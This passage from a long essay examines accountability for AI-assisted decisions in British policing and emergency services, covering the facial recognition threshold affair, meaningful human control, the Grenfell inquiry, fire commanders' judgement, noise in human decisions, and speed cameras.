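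At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have reduced the number of searches with a result from about 14,000 to 3,500. The forces had a serious argument, because some of the lost results would have identified real offenders and a trained reviewer might have rejected the incorrect ones. But the two percentages do not show how many of the lost results were correct. A search for someone the police have never photographed should return nothing, so part of the fall may have been an improvement. To judge the trade-off, the police chiefs needed to know how many correct and incorrect suspects each threshold produced in each group.

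The Home Office published the test results in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs had learned of the bias. It said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to include some groups incorrectly. Wilding and Boffey report that, at certain settings, the algorithm produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, which could run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and that the police had reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office did not mention that the NPCC had raised the threshold and lowered it again. Neither body would tell the journalists which threshold the police were now using.

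The Home Office's reassurance depended heavily on human review. It explained that trained users and investigating officers look at every potential match, which reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. Green's criticism fits this case closely, because officials knew that the tool made more mistakes about some groups, kept it in use, and relied on reviewers to catch those mistakes. The summary reports that the algorithm finds the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person's photograph is in the database, but it gives no figure for how often reviewers reject incorrect matches.

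Some evidence suggests that the reviewers do well. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a false match, and the wrongful arrest that POST mentions came two months later.

If a reviewer in November 2024 had passed on a photograph of an innocent Black woman and an investigator had arrested her, the reviewer would have had to explain why he thought she looked like the suspect. He could not have explained why the search used the lower threshold when the higher one might have kept her photograph off his list, because the NPCC had made that choice. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the use of these searches, so there was at least a forum that could question the people in charge.

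### Buying without understanding

The police chiefs who reversed the threshold had at least seen the test results, but other leaders may know much less about their tools. William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, warned in May 2026 that forces were buying powerful biometric and AI-assisted technology without fully understanding it, according to Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026). He had spoken to some of these forces or heard about them from others.

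In 2022, Webster's office surveyed police forces about their surveillance cameras in public places. It found no evidence that they used the National Decision Model when they bought new equipment. A constable may therefore have to give better reasons for a ten-minute stop than the force can give for a surveillance system. The survey is several years old and does not deal with AI in particular, and Webster planned to repeat it in summer 2026. He supports central purchasing because he expects it to bring more careful checks. He said his small team could not properly scrutinise all 43 territorial forces every year.

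A call handler with an hour's training did not choose to know so little about the software, but a police force can ask how often it fails before signing the contract. A force that doesn't ask is at fault for not knowing, although the supplier shares the fault if it withheld the information.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a more general theory of what control should involve. It addresses the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control but few could say what that meant. The more recent paper *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that adding a person is not enough, because that person may be unable to intervene in a system that works far faster than people do.

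One of the theory's two conditions, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends on how well the system's behaviour changes along with its controllers' reasons and goals. In engineering, control often means a causal link instead, such as a hand on a lever. A caller's fear, for example, is a reason to send help faster, but software that ranks calls only by their transcribed words cannot respond to fear in a voice. The control room as a whole still can if the call handler is free to raise the ranking, but it responds less well if he has to argue for every change.

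The tracing condition requires that what a system does can be traced back to at least one person, among those who designed it or use it, who has a proper moral understanding of it. This person should know roughly what the system can do and accept that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. If a police force doesn't understand what it has bought, it may have no such person on its staff.

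The threshold decision probably met the tracing condition, since police chiefs had seen the findings about bias before they lowered the threshold again. Tracking is harder to judge because people had conflicting reasons. Investigators wanted more leads, while innocent Black women had good reason not to want a biased algorithm to put them under suspicion. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to clinical software, notes that applying the tracking condition requires deciding whose reasons count, and which ones. The NPCC decided in favour of the investigators, and the theory implies that it should have to defend that choice.

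### The precedent of Grenfell Tower

The British public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which did not involve AI, criticised both the commanders and the service that trained them. Early on 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the combustible cladding of the tower, a block of flats in west London, and seventy-two people died. The London Fire Brigade had advised residents to stay in their flats. This is normally sound advice because the walls and doors of each flat should contain a fire, but they failed to do so that night.

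The Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its first report in October 2019. The chairman, the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, found that the commanders could and should have decided between 1.30 and 1.50 am to evacuate the tower, and that this would probably have saved lives. The brigade did not abandon the "stay put" advice until 2.47 am. He criticised the early commanders for failing to take control or change their strategy.

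He also found the brigade's planning and preparation gravely inadequate. It had not trained its commanders to recognise when a tower needed evacuating or to organise an evacuation. It had not trained them in the dangers of combustible cladding either, although some senior officers knew of similar fires abroad. Control room staff kept assuming that crews would reach the callers. Moore-Bick thought the brigade should have learned the danger of that assumption from the 2009 Lakanal House fire, which killed six people.

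"Stay put" resembled a software recommendation in that it was usually right, the institution backed it, and the commanders had never learned to recognise when it would fail. Moore-Bick criticised the commanders' decisions despite their lack of training, and he also held the brigade responsible. But the inquiry dealt with the night of the fire first and left the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation mostly to its final report in 2024. For nearly five years, its published criticism fell mainly on the fire service, the people closest to the disaster.

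### If everyone is accountable

Critics worry that spreading accountability this widely lets everyone escape it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands" in 1996, and the Therac-25 was one of her examples. According to Elish, so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to see what the key individuals had done. The same problem could arise with PC Adams, who arrested a man after glancing at a facial recognition alert. He could blame poor training and a low threshold, the force could blame him for not comparing the photographs, and the supplier could point out that the force had chosen the threshold. Even if they were all telling the truth, the man would still have no proper explanation.

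Adams can be fully accountable even if the force is accountable too. The objection assumes otherwise because it treats accountability as a fixed amount to be divided between them. Suppose a sergeant tells two officers to search a prisoner separately for anything he could use to hurt himself, and neither does. Each has failed completely, and neither is partly excused because the other failed too. In the same way, the force's share in what happened does not partly excuse Adams. PC Begum had the same training and the same alert, and she found out in four minutes that the man was innocent. The force may still have to explain its training and its threshold.

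Overlapping duties can make people less careful. A reviewer may check a match less carefully because an investigator will look at it later, and the investigator may do the same because a trained reviewer has already approved it. It helps if each person has a specific task and knows about it beforehand, because once something has gone wrong, everyone has a reason to say the task was someone else's.

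CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) sets out duties of this kind for British police. CENTRIC is a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, and the guidance comes from a project known as AIPAS, short for AI Accountability in Policing and Security. Every AI system in use should have one designated person who is accountable for how it works, what it produces and whether people use it properly. Other duties depend on a person's role:

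- Chief officers should be able to show that the force needs the tool and what might happen without it. They should also name someone to assess and monitor its risks.
- Users should know the tool's limits, when to overrule it and how to report a fault. They remain responsible for their final decisions.
- Oversight bodies should make sure they have the records and technical knowledge to question the force.

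The duties also change over the life of a tool. Before buying it, the force should record who is responsible for its design, purchase, operation, maintenance and withdrawal. The contract should let the force audit the tool and require the supplier to document how the model works and what data it uses. Once the tool is running, the force should log decisions, look for biased results, report errors to the supplier and know who has the authority to pause or stop the tool. When it retires the tool, the force should keep the decision logs and resolve outstanding complaints, so that someone harmed in the tool's last month of use can still get an answer.

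Under such a scheme, a named person would have had to record why the extra leads from the lower threshold justified the extra errors, and oversight bodies could have asked to see the record. The NPCC made its decision seven months before the guidance appeared. Webster told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires transparency and the timely publication of relevant research.

The guidance is only advice, though, and much of it consists of questions that a chief officer could answer badly without penalty. CENTRIC asks chief officers whether mandatory human oversight is enforceable in practice. Green would also ask whether that oversight catches errors. The designated person could become a crumple zone too. If the force chose a middle manager who had no power to switch the tool off or change the contract, accountability would move up one level without reaching the people in control.

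### The invented call, traced backwards

If accountability follows control, then in the invented case of the call handler who accepted a low-urgency ranking, we need to ask what each person other than the killer could have changed and what they knew at the time.

The dispatcher, who sent the only free patrol elsewhere, has the least to explain. She saw a low ranking and no sign of the call handler's doubt. If he had typed "caller sounds frightened" and she had ignored it, she would have much more to explain. The call handler heard the caller's voice, so he has more to explain than she does, though he can fairly mention the six people waiting and the extra typing.

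His shift supervisor would have to say whether her three-minute limit had an exception for callers who could not speak freely. If her managers judged her by the average length of a call, they would have to explain why.

The managers also have to explain the cut-off, the short training and the screen that discouraged overrides. They could have asked a few call handlers to try the software with actors whispering on the phone, roughly the kind of test Green proposes. They could also have checked how often staff overrode the ranking. If almost nobody did, the software might have been excellent, or the staff might have stopped checking it, and the managers needed to find out which.

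The engineers' responsibility depends on whether they told the managers that the software failed on quiet speech. If they shared their test results and the managers bought the software anyway, the managers have to explain why they accepted the risk. If the engineers kept the results to themselves, the managers have a better excuse, though a weak one if they never asked for them. Either way, the engineers have to explain why the screen showed a confident ranking and no warning about the sound.

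Ministers and regulators were the least directly involved in the call and probably knew nothing about this software, but they knew that forces could buy such tools without independent testing. Unlike any single force, they could have required testing for all forces.

The call handler's decision affected one caller, but the missing warning affected every quiet caller in every control room that used the software. An engineer could perhaps have added the warning in an afternoon.

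## The case for tools that support human judgement

A warning about poor sound would have helped the call handler only if he could still act on it. If the software had sent patrols by itself, in order of rank, his doubt about the caller's voice would have made no difference. People who want AI to support operators think this freedom to act on a doubt is worth protecting even when the software is good. Much of their evidence about skilled judgement comes from firefighters.

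### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, asked 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, how they had handled difficult incidents. The US Army paid for the research because it wanted to build better decision aids. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. The officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points, although the researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to compare just two options. At more than 80% of the points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do, usually in less than a minute, and many officers did not feel they had made a decision.

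Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

1. Cues. The commander takes in details such as the colour of the smoke, the type of building and how the roof feels underfoot.
2. Recognition. The details match a type of situation the commander knows. According to Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, recognition brings with it a typical action, plausible goals, a sense of which cues matter and expectations about what will happen next.
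3. Mental simulation. If there is time or some doubt, the commander imagines carrying out the action. If it would go wrong, the commander changes it or thinks of another.
4. Action. The commander acts and watches whether events match the expectations. If they don't, the commander looks at the situation afresh.

One commander went through the third step several times in under a minute. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down, barely conscious, from the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastened at the front, and turning her over would have endangered everyone. He rejected a standard strap for the same reason. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which could fasten from behind. The belt seemed workable when he imagined using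 it, but it was made for people in thick protective coats, and she slipped out of it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised afterwards that a simple rope would have been better. The model predicts only that this method will quickly produce an option that seems workable, as it did here.

Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally would. Software given only the address, building type and water pressure would have had no basis for recommending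 an evacuation.

The researchers relied on officers' memories and offered the model as a hypothesis. They also found a clear limit to it. When a huge fire broke out at an oil pumping station, the local fire chiefs, who had never seen anything similar, spent days debating what to do. They succeeded largely because they called in consultants who had fought such fires before.

People also learn less from experience when they don't find out whether they were right. A commander who sprays water on the source of a fire should see the smoke turn whitish within about a minute. A police officer who assesses the risk of domestic abuse may never learn what happened to the victim, which may partly explain why the officers studied by Grogger and colleagues predicted so badly. The model is therefore a better reason to trust an experienced fire commander than to trust a police officer's prediction of repeat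 abuse.

Klein and colleagues also suspected that software offering options would go unused under time pressure, or make decisions worse, while software that helps people understand the situation would improve them. A screen at the warehouse fire might show where the roof is hottest and how fast the temperature is rising. If it displayed "withdraw crews" instead, the commander might start by imagining how to carry out that instruction and never consider the option her own experience would have suggested. She could still reject a disastrous instruction after simulating it mentally, but a poor option can pass that test, as the ladder belt did.

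### Details that nobody wrote down

Supporters also have a moral argument that goes back to Aristotle. He observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, so they sometimes give the wrong result in cases the lawmaker did not foresee. A fair judge then corrects the law by asking what the lawmaker would have wanted.

Suppose a live facial recognition camera correctly identifies a woman whom the police suspect of stealing from a supermarket. The officer who stops her finds her pushing her disabled father to a hospital appointment. Arresting her would leave him alone on the pavement, so the officer takes her address and arranges to interview her at the police station the next day. This is a judgement about proportionality, which means that the harm an action does should be reasonable given what it achieves. The officer might go further out of mercy. If he learns that she stole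 food because she had no money, he might think a warning is enough, even though a prosecution would also be proportionate.

A programmer could add an exception for people caring for a relative, but each exception covers only the cases somebody has thought of. The next suspect might be a locksmith on the way to free a child from a hot car.

This argument is weaker against a modern language model than against a fixed list of rules, because an officer could describe the woman's situation to the model in ordinary words and might get sensible advice. But somebody still has to notice her father and see that he matters. The officer's presence at the scene is a reason to let him ask for advice and make the choice.

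Discretion lets an officer be unfair as well as merciful. He might offer an interview to a woman who reminds him of his sister and arrest another whose accent he dislikes. A strict rule would treat both women alike, although it might mean arresting both. People who defend discretion therefore need a way to see how officers use it across many cases, such as a record of whom they arrested, whom they let go and why.

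### Reasons for the person affected

When a police officer stops a woman and she asks why, he can tell her. She can reply that he has the wrong person or explain her circumstances, and he can change his mind. If software ranked emergency calls and sent patrols by itself, a caller who waited too long could get only part of such an explanation. A manager could tell her why the force had bought the software, and an engineer could list the factors that lowered her call's ranking. But nobody could give her their reasons for making her wait, because no person had considered whether her call should wait.

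Klein's findings complicate this argument. The officer in the burning house could not have explained his order when he gave it. If skilled people often act on things they can't put into words, they may be little better than software at giving reasons. However, Klein's interviewers, who usually spent about two hours with each officer, were able to identify what he had reacted to, which was the heat, the quiet and the water's failure to control the fire. With careful questions, a commander can often explain a decision afterwards, although memory may make the reasoning seem more orderly than it was. An officer who acted from prejudice can also invent a respectable reason, so an investigator should compare the explanation with other evidence, such as body-worn video.

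### What police chiefs have promised

British police leaders have officially adopted much of this position. On 28 September 2023, all members of the National Police Chiefs' Council endorsed its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023). Its principles are that AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust, according to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*. Chief constables and elected police and crime commissioners are responsible for upholding them.

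The College of Policing's *Data ethics principles* require a human to make the final decision whenever information from a data-driven tool could lead to a decision that affects people. The National Police Chiefs' Council also promises the public, in *Policing will always use artificial intelligence responsibly*, that AI "is not replacing officers". It gives domestic abuse and violent disorder as examples of work that will always need a trained officer to make the final decisions.

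These commitments leave developers and users a lot of discretion. The covenant requires them to give "due regard" to its principles, so they must consider the principles seriously but can depart from them if they have reasons to. A call handler who clicks "accept" on every ranking still makes the final decision in the College's sense. Privacy International, a campaign group, doubted that the College's guidance would guarantee lawful decisions. It pointed out that forces should already have been checking their tools against the law and did not appear to be.

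The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. This is the first of the four laws he proposes. He argues that professional work involves choosing between values as well as processing information, and that professionals owe duties to the people they serve. He is much more willing to let machines take over dangerous or degrading work. By that standard, a fire service could welcome a robot that searches burning buildings and still object to software that decides which callers have to wait.

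Pasquale's argument assumes that workers have the training and independence of professionals. A call handler with an hour's instruction and a three-minute limit has little of either. A police force would have to change his job as well as his software for the argument to apply to him.

### Thirty people and 13 uses of AI

Support for human judgement extends beyond police chiefs and academics. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) held a one-day workshop in the UK where they asked 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and four academics to assess 13 possible uses of AI in policing, with particular attention to racial bias.

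The participants worked in six mixed groups, which the organisers reshuffled at lunchtime. For each use, a group read an information sheet and agreed on a rating. Green meant that the police could use the tool with minimal checks, amber that they should use it only in specific contexts with rigorous checks, and red that they should not use it. Some groups ran out of time or left the rating blank. The groups gave these ratings to the uses closest to the decisions of officers and call handlers:

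| Use of AI | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls, statements and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Classifying or summarising reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |

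Jorgensen and colleagues write that participants rejected three uses outright, apparently the three with an average rating worse than amber. Predicting reoffending was the only use rated red by every group that assessed it.

The groups kept asking whether a tool would help an officer decide or in effect decide for the officer. They were more willing to accept tools that added information, and they gave higher risk ratings to tools that might displace human judgement. The answer often depended on how the police would use the tool. For example, some participants valued a prediction of who might become a victim as a "second voice" alongside the officer's own view, but thought it high risk if officers relied on it alone. They also wanted officers to remain accountable for the decision.

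Whether a tool informs or displaces human judgement does not explain every rating. Participants objected to the very idea of predicting reoffending. They believed bias was built into it and doubted that a prediction would prevent any crime. Some suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or a job. With transcription, they worried more about whether the software would understand people. They considered it unacceptable for 999 calls, where it failed the invented caller.

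The workshop was small, and the organisers recruited mainly through people already working with the police on racial inequality. Communities that refuse to work with the police were absent. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that a police force or supplier would be misusing their results by citing them as support for adopting a tool. Their study is better evidence of how informed people reason about these tools than of what the public wants.

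### Turning the principle into a screen

Official guidance often says that a human should be involved but not what the human should do, which a designer has to specify. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) finds the same gap in earlier research on police officers' attitudes.

The operator could record his own assessment before seeing the software's. For example, the call handler could choose an urgency level before seeing the software's ranking, so that he forms his own view of the call first. If he chose "high" and the software then showed "low", the disagreement would be obvious, and the screen could alert a supervisor. Similarly, a reviewer searching for a face could note the distinctive features of the person in the image before seeing the list of candidates. This works less well for live facial recognition, since the officer usually has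 no reason to look at a passer-by until the alert arrives.

The tool should also show where its output came from and how uncertain it is. A transcript could mark words transcribed with low confidence and let the call handler replay them. A summary could link each statement to the original record. But extra information can be a burden. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that AI guidance can add to people's mental workload when it is hard to verify. A call handler with two minutes can use a message such as "surname unclear" but has no time to read a page of probabilities.

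Operators also need an easy way to do something the software did not suggest. Raising a ranking should take about as little effort as accepting it, and the call handler should not need a supervisor's permission to act on his doubt. The screen does not have to list every possible response, which Klein and colleagues thought would be unhelpful under time pressure.

An agency can record why staff agree with a recommendation as well as why they override one, so that managers can learn why staff followed a bad recommendation. A reviewer would learn much more from a short note, such as "Agree, caller calm, suspect has left", than from a click. Writing a reason every time would take too long in a busy control room, so a force could ask for a few words in serious cases and in a random sample of the rest.

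Public safety professionals seem to want tools that support their judgement. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026) describes a system that helps police search and summarise video from several ground robots. Participants valued the help but expected the system to fit within their existing legal and professional rules.

### A tool for missing-persons cases

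Jorgensen and colleagues cite a tool for missing-persons investigations by Labedzka and colleagues as an example of AI that supports officers. It uses a language model to summarise case information, adds rule-based visualisations, and links its output to the sources. The designers wanted to help officers make sense of a case under time pressure while leaving them professionally accountable for their actions.

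Each part can make up for a weakness in another. A language model can shorten a long file so that an officer has time to read it, but it may leave out a detail or make one up. A chart produced by fixed rules will not add a sighting that isn't in the records, but it will repeat any mistake in them. An officer who reads in the summary that a missing teenager has no history of self-harm can follow the link and find that the claim came from a stepfather who had known her for only a month.

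The officer still has to judge how reliable a statement is, and experience helps. In *Enhancing missing persons search strategies through technological touchpoints*, an experiment on searches using CCTV, police experts judged the reliability of information more accurately than novices.

This kind of tool also suits the way officers should investigate. The College of Policing treats risk to a missing person as a continuum, with blurred boundaries between the levels, and advises investigators to reassess it as new information emerges. A single score produced on the first evening could discourage reassessment, while an updated summary with links could help investigators see what had changed.

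Jorgensen and colleagues do not report whether the tool helps officers find people sooner or make fewer mistakes. One of them, Miri Zilka, also helped create it, so their praise is not independent. The tool illustrates the design principles well, but its benefits still need testing.

### When there is no time to check

The most practical objection is that tools meant to support human judgement end up replacing it when people are busy. Suppose a call handler spends five minutes on each call. New software saves him a minute and a half of typing and searching, but he needs a minute to check its work properly, so the net saving is 30 seconds. If his managers count the whole minute and a half and plan for calls of three and a half minutes, they leave no time for checking. He still formally makes the final decision, but he can keep up only by accepting the software's work without checking it properly.

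One group at the workshop asked how much time transcription would save "if everything is being checked over". Managers have an incentive to overlook this question because they often buy AI to save money. The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026) describes Untrite Thrive, software that helps English control rooms decide how to allocate resources. The paper links such tools to a government drive for efficiency and lower costs.

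Officers who use facial recognition can stop checking its matches even when they have been told that a match is only a lead. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, reports that the police inspectorate found some officers treating the software's scores as entirely accurate and failing to make follow-up inquiries. This finding does not establish how common the problem is or whether workload caused it, but it shows that a person can make the final decision, as the rules require, without exercising judgement.

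Agencies can include time for checking recommendations in their staffing plans, measure how long staff spend on them, and watch for people who agree with nearly all of them. When too many calls are waiting, agencies can bring in more staff or openly switch to a simpler procedure. If an agency cannot make time for checking, it should admit that the software is making the decision and justify the tool on that basis.

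### Whether to withhold some tools

Campaigners go further, arguing that the police should not have a tool, or should have it only under strict limits, if human checks are unreliable and the tool can do serious harm. Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using the current algorithm for retrospective searches, with its biased settings and so few safeguards. It accepts that these searches may have a place if the law limits them in the same way as DNA and fingerprints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wants governments to stop using facial recognition altogether.

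The workshop suggests that a tool's purpose can also be a reason to withhold it. The groups that rejected predictions of reoffending objected to the purpose, so better screens and more checking time would not have satisfied them. Human review cannot make a bad purpose acceptable, though it can catch some wrong results.

Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, argues against bans and moratoria on facial recognition. He says they would have prevented the police from learning to use the technology safely, arresting more than 900 wanted people in a single year, and conducting two independent audits of whether it treats groups fairly. He argues that legislators need evidence from practical experience to regulate well. He also compares today's opposition to earlier campaigns against CCTV, which he says is now widely considered indispensable for solving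 crimes.

Gikay wants outside regulation of how the police use facial recognition. He proposes legal thresholds for using it, a list of offences too minor to justify it, independent approval for some deployments, and a body that could enforce standards and handle complaints. He is sceptical of software that claims to recognise emotions, and he wants stronger evidence before the police make full use of tools that identify people's clothing or belongings. His position is closer to Big Brother Watch's than his criticism of campaigners suggests, though he would let the police continue using facial recognition while the law is updated.

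The benefits he describes are real, but the figure of 900 arrests does not show how many of those people the police would have found anyway. Lawal gives a better example of the harm a broad ban could do in *AI for intelligence, investigations and public protection*. After one major police force introduced an AI voice assistant for non-emergency calls, the share of callers who gave up before getting through fell from 63% to less than 1%, and the average wait fell to eight seconds. The team behind the assistant warned that new leadership, training and procedures had also contributed. Still, a rule against every tool that takes over part of a person's job could have left many of those callers without an answer.

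Gikay is also right that using a tool can produce evidence about it. In March 2026, Essex Police paused live facial recognition after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. At a threshold that prevented false identifications of Black people, the system was more likely to catch wanted Black people than wanted people of other ethnicities. But members of the public bear the risk while the police are learning, so a force should first learn what it can by testing the system on volunteers. It could then run a short trial on the street with an independent evaluator and decide in advance which results would end the trial.

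The argument for learning through use is weaker for tools that the authorities have already used for decades. Jorgensen and colleagues say that tools for predicting reoffending were supposed to reduce racial bias and keep low-risk offenders out of prison, but that the evidence shows they did neither. Someone who wants to keep using them needs a better reason than gathering more evidence.

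## The case for tools that replace human judgement

Discretion allows officers to be unfair as well as merciful, so supporters of replacing human judgement would remove discretion from some tasks altogether. People would write a rule in advance, a machine would apply it to every case, and anyone who thought the result was wrong could complain afterwards.

Supporters of this approach don't have to believe that machines are wise. Their argument starts from how erratic people are.

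### Noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a global financial services firm. Staff at both were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but the offices returned very different quotes. The paper calls this unwanted variation between judgements of the same case "noise".

Researchers compared the judgements that different employees at one insurance company made about identical cases. The typical gap between two underwriters' prices for the same policy was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. If two quotes averaged £1,000, a 55% gap would mean quotes of £725 and £1,275. For claims adjusters the gap was 43%. The researchers also asked 828 senior executives how much they expected expert judgements to vary, and the median answer was 10%.

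Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) argue in *When noise influences decision making* that noise is likely wherever people make judgements. One person's judgements can also vary. A call handler may rank the same call higher at the start of a shift than at four in the morning.

Noise differs from bias, which is an error that leans the same way on average. Statisticians combine the two in a simple formula, where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements:

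mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right urgency for a call is 6 on a ten-point scale, but half of the call handlers would rate it 4 and half would rate it 8. Their average is correct, so their bias is 0, but their noise is 2 and their mean squared error is 4. Software that always rates the call 5 has a bias of 1, no noise and a mean squared error of 1. A tool that is slightly wrong every time can therefore do better than people who are right on average. But if a fault makes the software rate the call 2 every time, its mean squared error is 16, and the same fault affects every similar call. Mean squared error also treats overrating and underrating as equally bad, which control room staff would not.

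Triage, which means deciding which patients to treat first, is closer to emergency work than insurance is. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* gives some evidence that doctors approach it differently. Some relied on official checklists or frailty scores, and others considered the available beds and equipment. Several thought that part of the decision went beyond any checklist. These differences in stated criteria do not show how often the doctors would have chosen different patients.

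Kahneman and his co-authors recommend tighter rules and guidelines as one remedy for noise. In a review for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling observes that reducing noise "amounts to asking humans to behave more like machines", and that computers are better at that. This supports replacing human judgement only where the rule is good. Whether software also makes fewer mistakes than people depends on the task.

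### Choosing whom to stop

An officer's choices can vary with a person's race as well as at random. Officers have particularly wide choice in traffic stops. In *Whren v United States* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that an officer who sees a traffic offence may stop the car even if his real motive is something else. Most drivers eventually break some traffic rule, so an officer who wants to stop a particular driver can usually find a lawful reason.

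In *Discretionless Policing* (2007), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at UC Davis, proposed automating traffic enforcement. Officers would then no longer choose which offenders to stop, and they would lose a common pretext for questioning or searching drivers.

The law professor Bennett Capers also wants technology to make policing fairer. In *Race, Technology, and the Future of Policing* (2016), he writes as a Black man in a country where, according to official statistics, one in three Black men can expect to go to prison. He would accept "redistributing privacy" in exchange for fairer policing. A scanner that detected guns under coats, for instance, would examine everyone who walked past, but would give officers less reason to frisk a young Black man on a hunch.

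An officer using the scanner would still decide what to do, so Capers's argument supports better information as much as it supports replacement. Joh's proposal would remove the officer's choice. Both proposals depend on where the equipment is placed and whether it works equally well on everyone. A city that put most of its cameras in Black neighbourhoods would fine more Black drivers even if no officer picked them out. The British facial search algorithm produced more false matches for Black women, which shows that discrimination can occur without a prejudiced officer.

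Many people nonetheless expect machines to be impartial. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized*, participants described autonomous computer programs as unbiased more often than they did humans. This is evidence of what people believe, so an agency would still have to test its program for bias.

### Testing the rule

An agency can test software in ways that it cannot test people. Before launch and each month afterwards, a police force could run 10,000 recorded calls through its ranking software twice, changing only the caller's name or postcode, and count how many rankings changed. A call handler who heard the same call twice would probably remember it, and one who knew about the test might take more care than usual.

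The test depends on the rule staying the same. If the supplier updates the software in March, the results of a February test apply to a rule that the force no longer uses. Some language models can also give different answers to the same question, so putting a machine in charge does not necessarily remove noise.

Testing for accuracy also requires an agreed right answer. For a car's speed, there is one.

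### What a speed camera decides

An officer with a handheld speed gun chooses which cars to aim at, decides whether to stop one doing 36 mph in a 30 mph zone, and may let the driver off with a warning. A fixed camera measures the speed of passing vehicles and photographs those above a set threshold. The driver's race, manner and excuses make no difference at that stage. In Britain, staff usually check the photographs to confirm the number plate before sending a notice, but they don't choose which drivers to catch.

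People still make the rules that speed cameras enforce. Parliament created the offence, and the authority responsible for the road usually sets the limit. Under the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, courts accept a camera's record only if a minister has approved that type of device. Guidance from police chiefs suggests enforcement from 10% above the limit plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. If an officer catches a driver at 34 mph in that zone, whether the driver is penalised depends on the officer's mood, whereas a camera set to the guideline applies the same policy to everybody and triggers no penalty at that speed.

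The police normally have 14 days to send a notice to the vehicle's registered keeper, who must name the driver. A driver who disputes the offence can refuse the fixed penalty and take the case to a magistrates' court. She might argue that somebody else was driving, that the speed limit sign was missing or that the device was faulty. She gets a human decision if she asks for one, but it comes after the accusation, and she risks a larger penalty if she loses.

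A camera error can affect a great many people. In December 2025, National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways, disclosed that since 2021 some cameras had lagged a few seconds behind changes to variable speed limit signs. As a result, some drivers obeyed the sign and still triggered the camera. The authorities promised refunds and said they would remove penalty points.

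### Nobody at the screen to blame

National Highways could not blame the fault on an officer who had failed to check a photograph, because that officer would not normally question the speed limit shown on the sign. The organisations that ran the system had to explain the fault. Supporters of replacing human judgement think this is a large advantage. When no operator makes the final decision, an agency has no "moral crumple zone" (a person who takes the blame for a system's failure), so it must answer for the rule itself.

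The argument works only if the agency admits that the rule is its own. If software dispatched patrols automatically, the chief constable who told shopkeepers that an objective system had ranked their calls last would have no call handler to blame, but he could still blame the system. To prevent that, the agency would have to publish the rule, name the person responsible for it, and give people an affordable way to challenge the result. Speed cameras come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A driver knows the limit, what the camera measured and which court can hear her case, whereas a caller who waits too long for a patrol may not know that software ranked her call.

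### Casualty triage without a human decision

Experienced medics with the same information may disagree about which of two wounded people to treat first. In March 2022, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment to find out whether software could take over such decisions. Its call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), asked for "human-off-the-loop" systems and ruled out any approach that needed a person to make the difficult decisions. It named first response and disaster relief as similar fields.

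DARPA gave two examples of the software it eventually wanted. Soldiers with little medical training could use software modelled on a group of trusted medics, and the commander of a field hospital could use software tuned to his or her own priorities. DARPA expected that the commander "would likely be held responsible" for the software's decisions, so removing the human decision would not necessarily protect an individual from blame.

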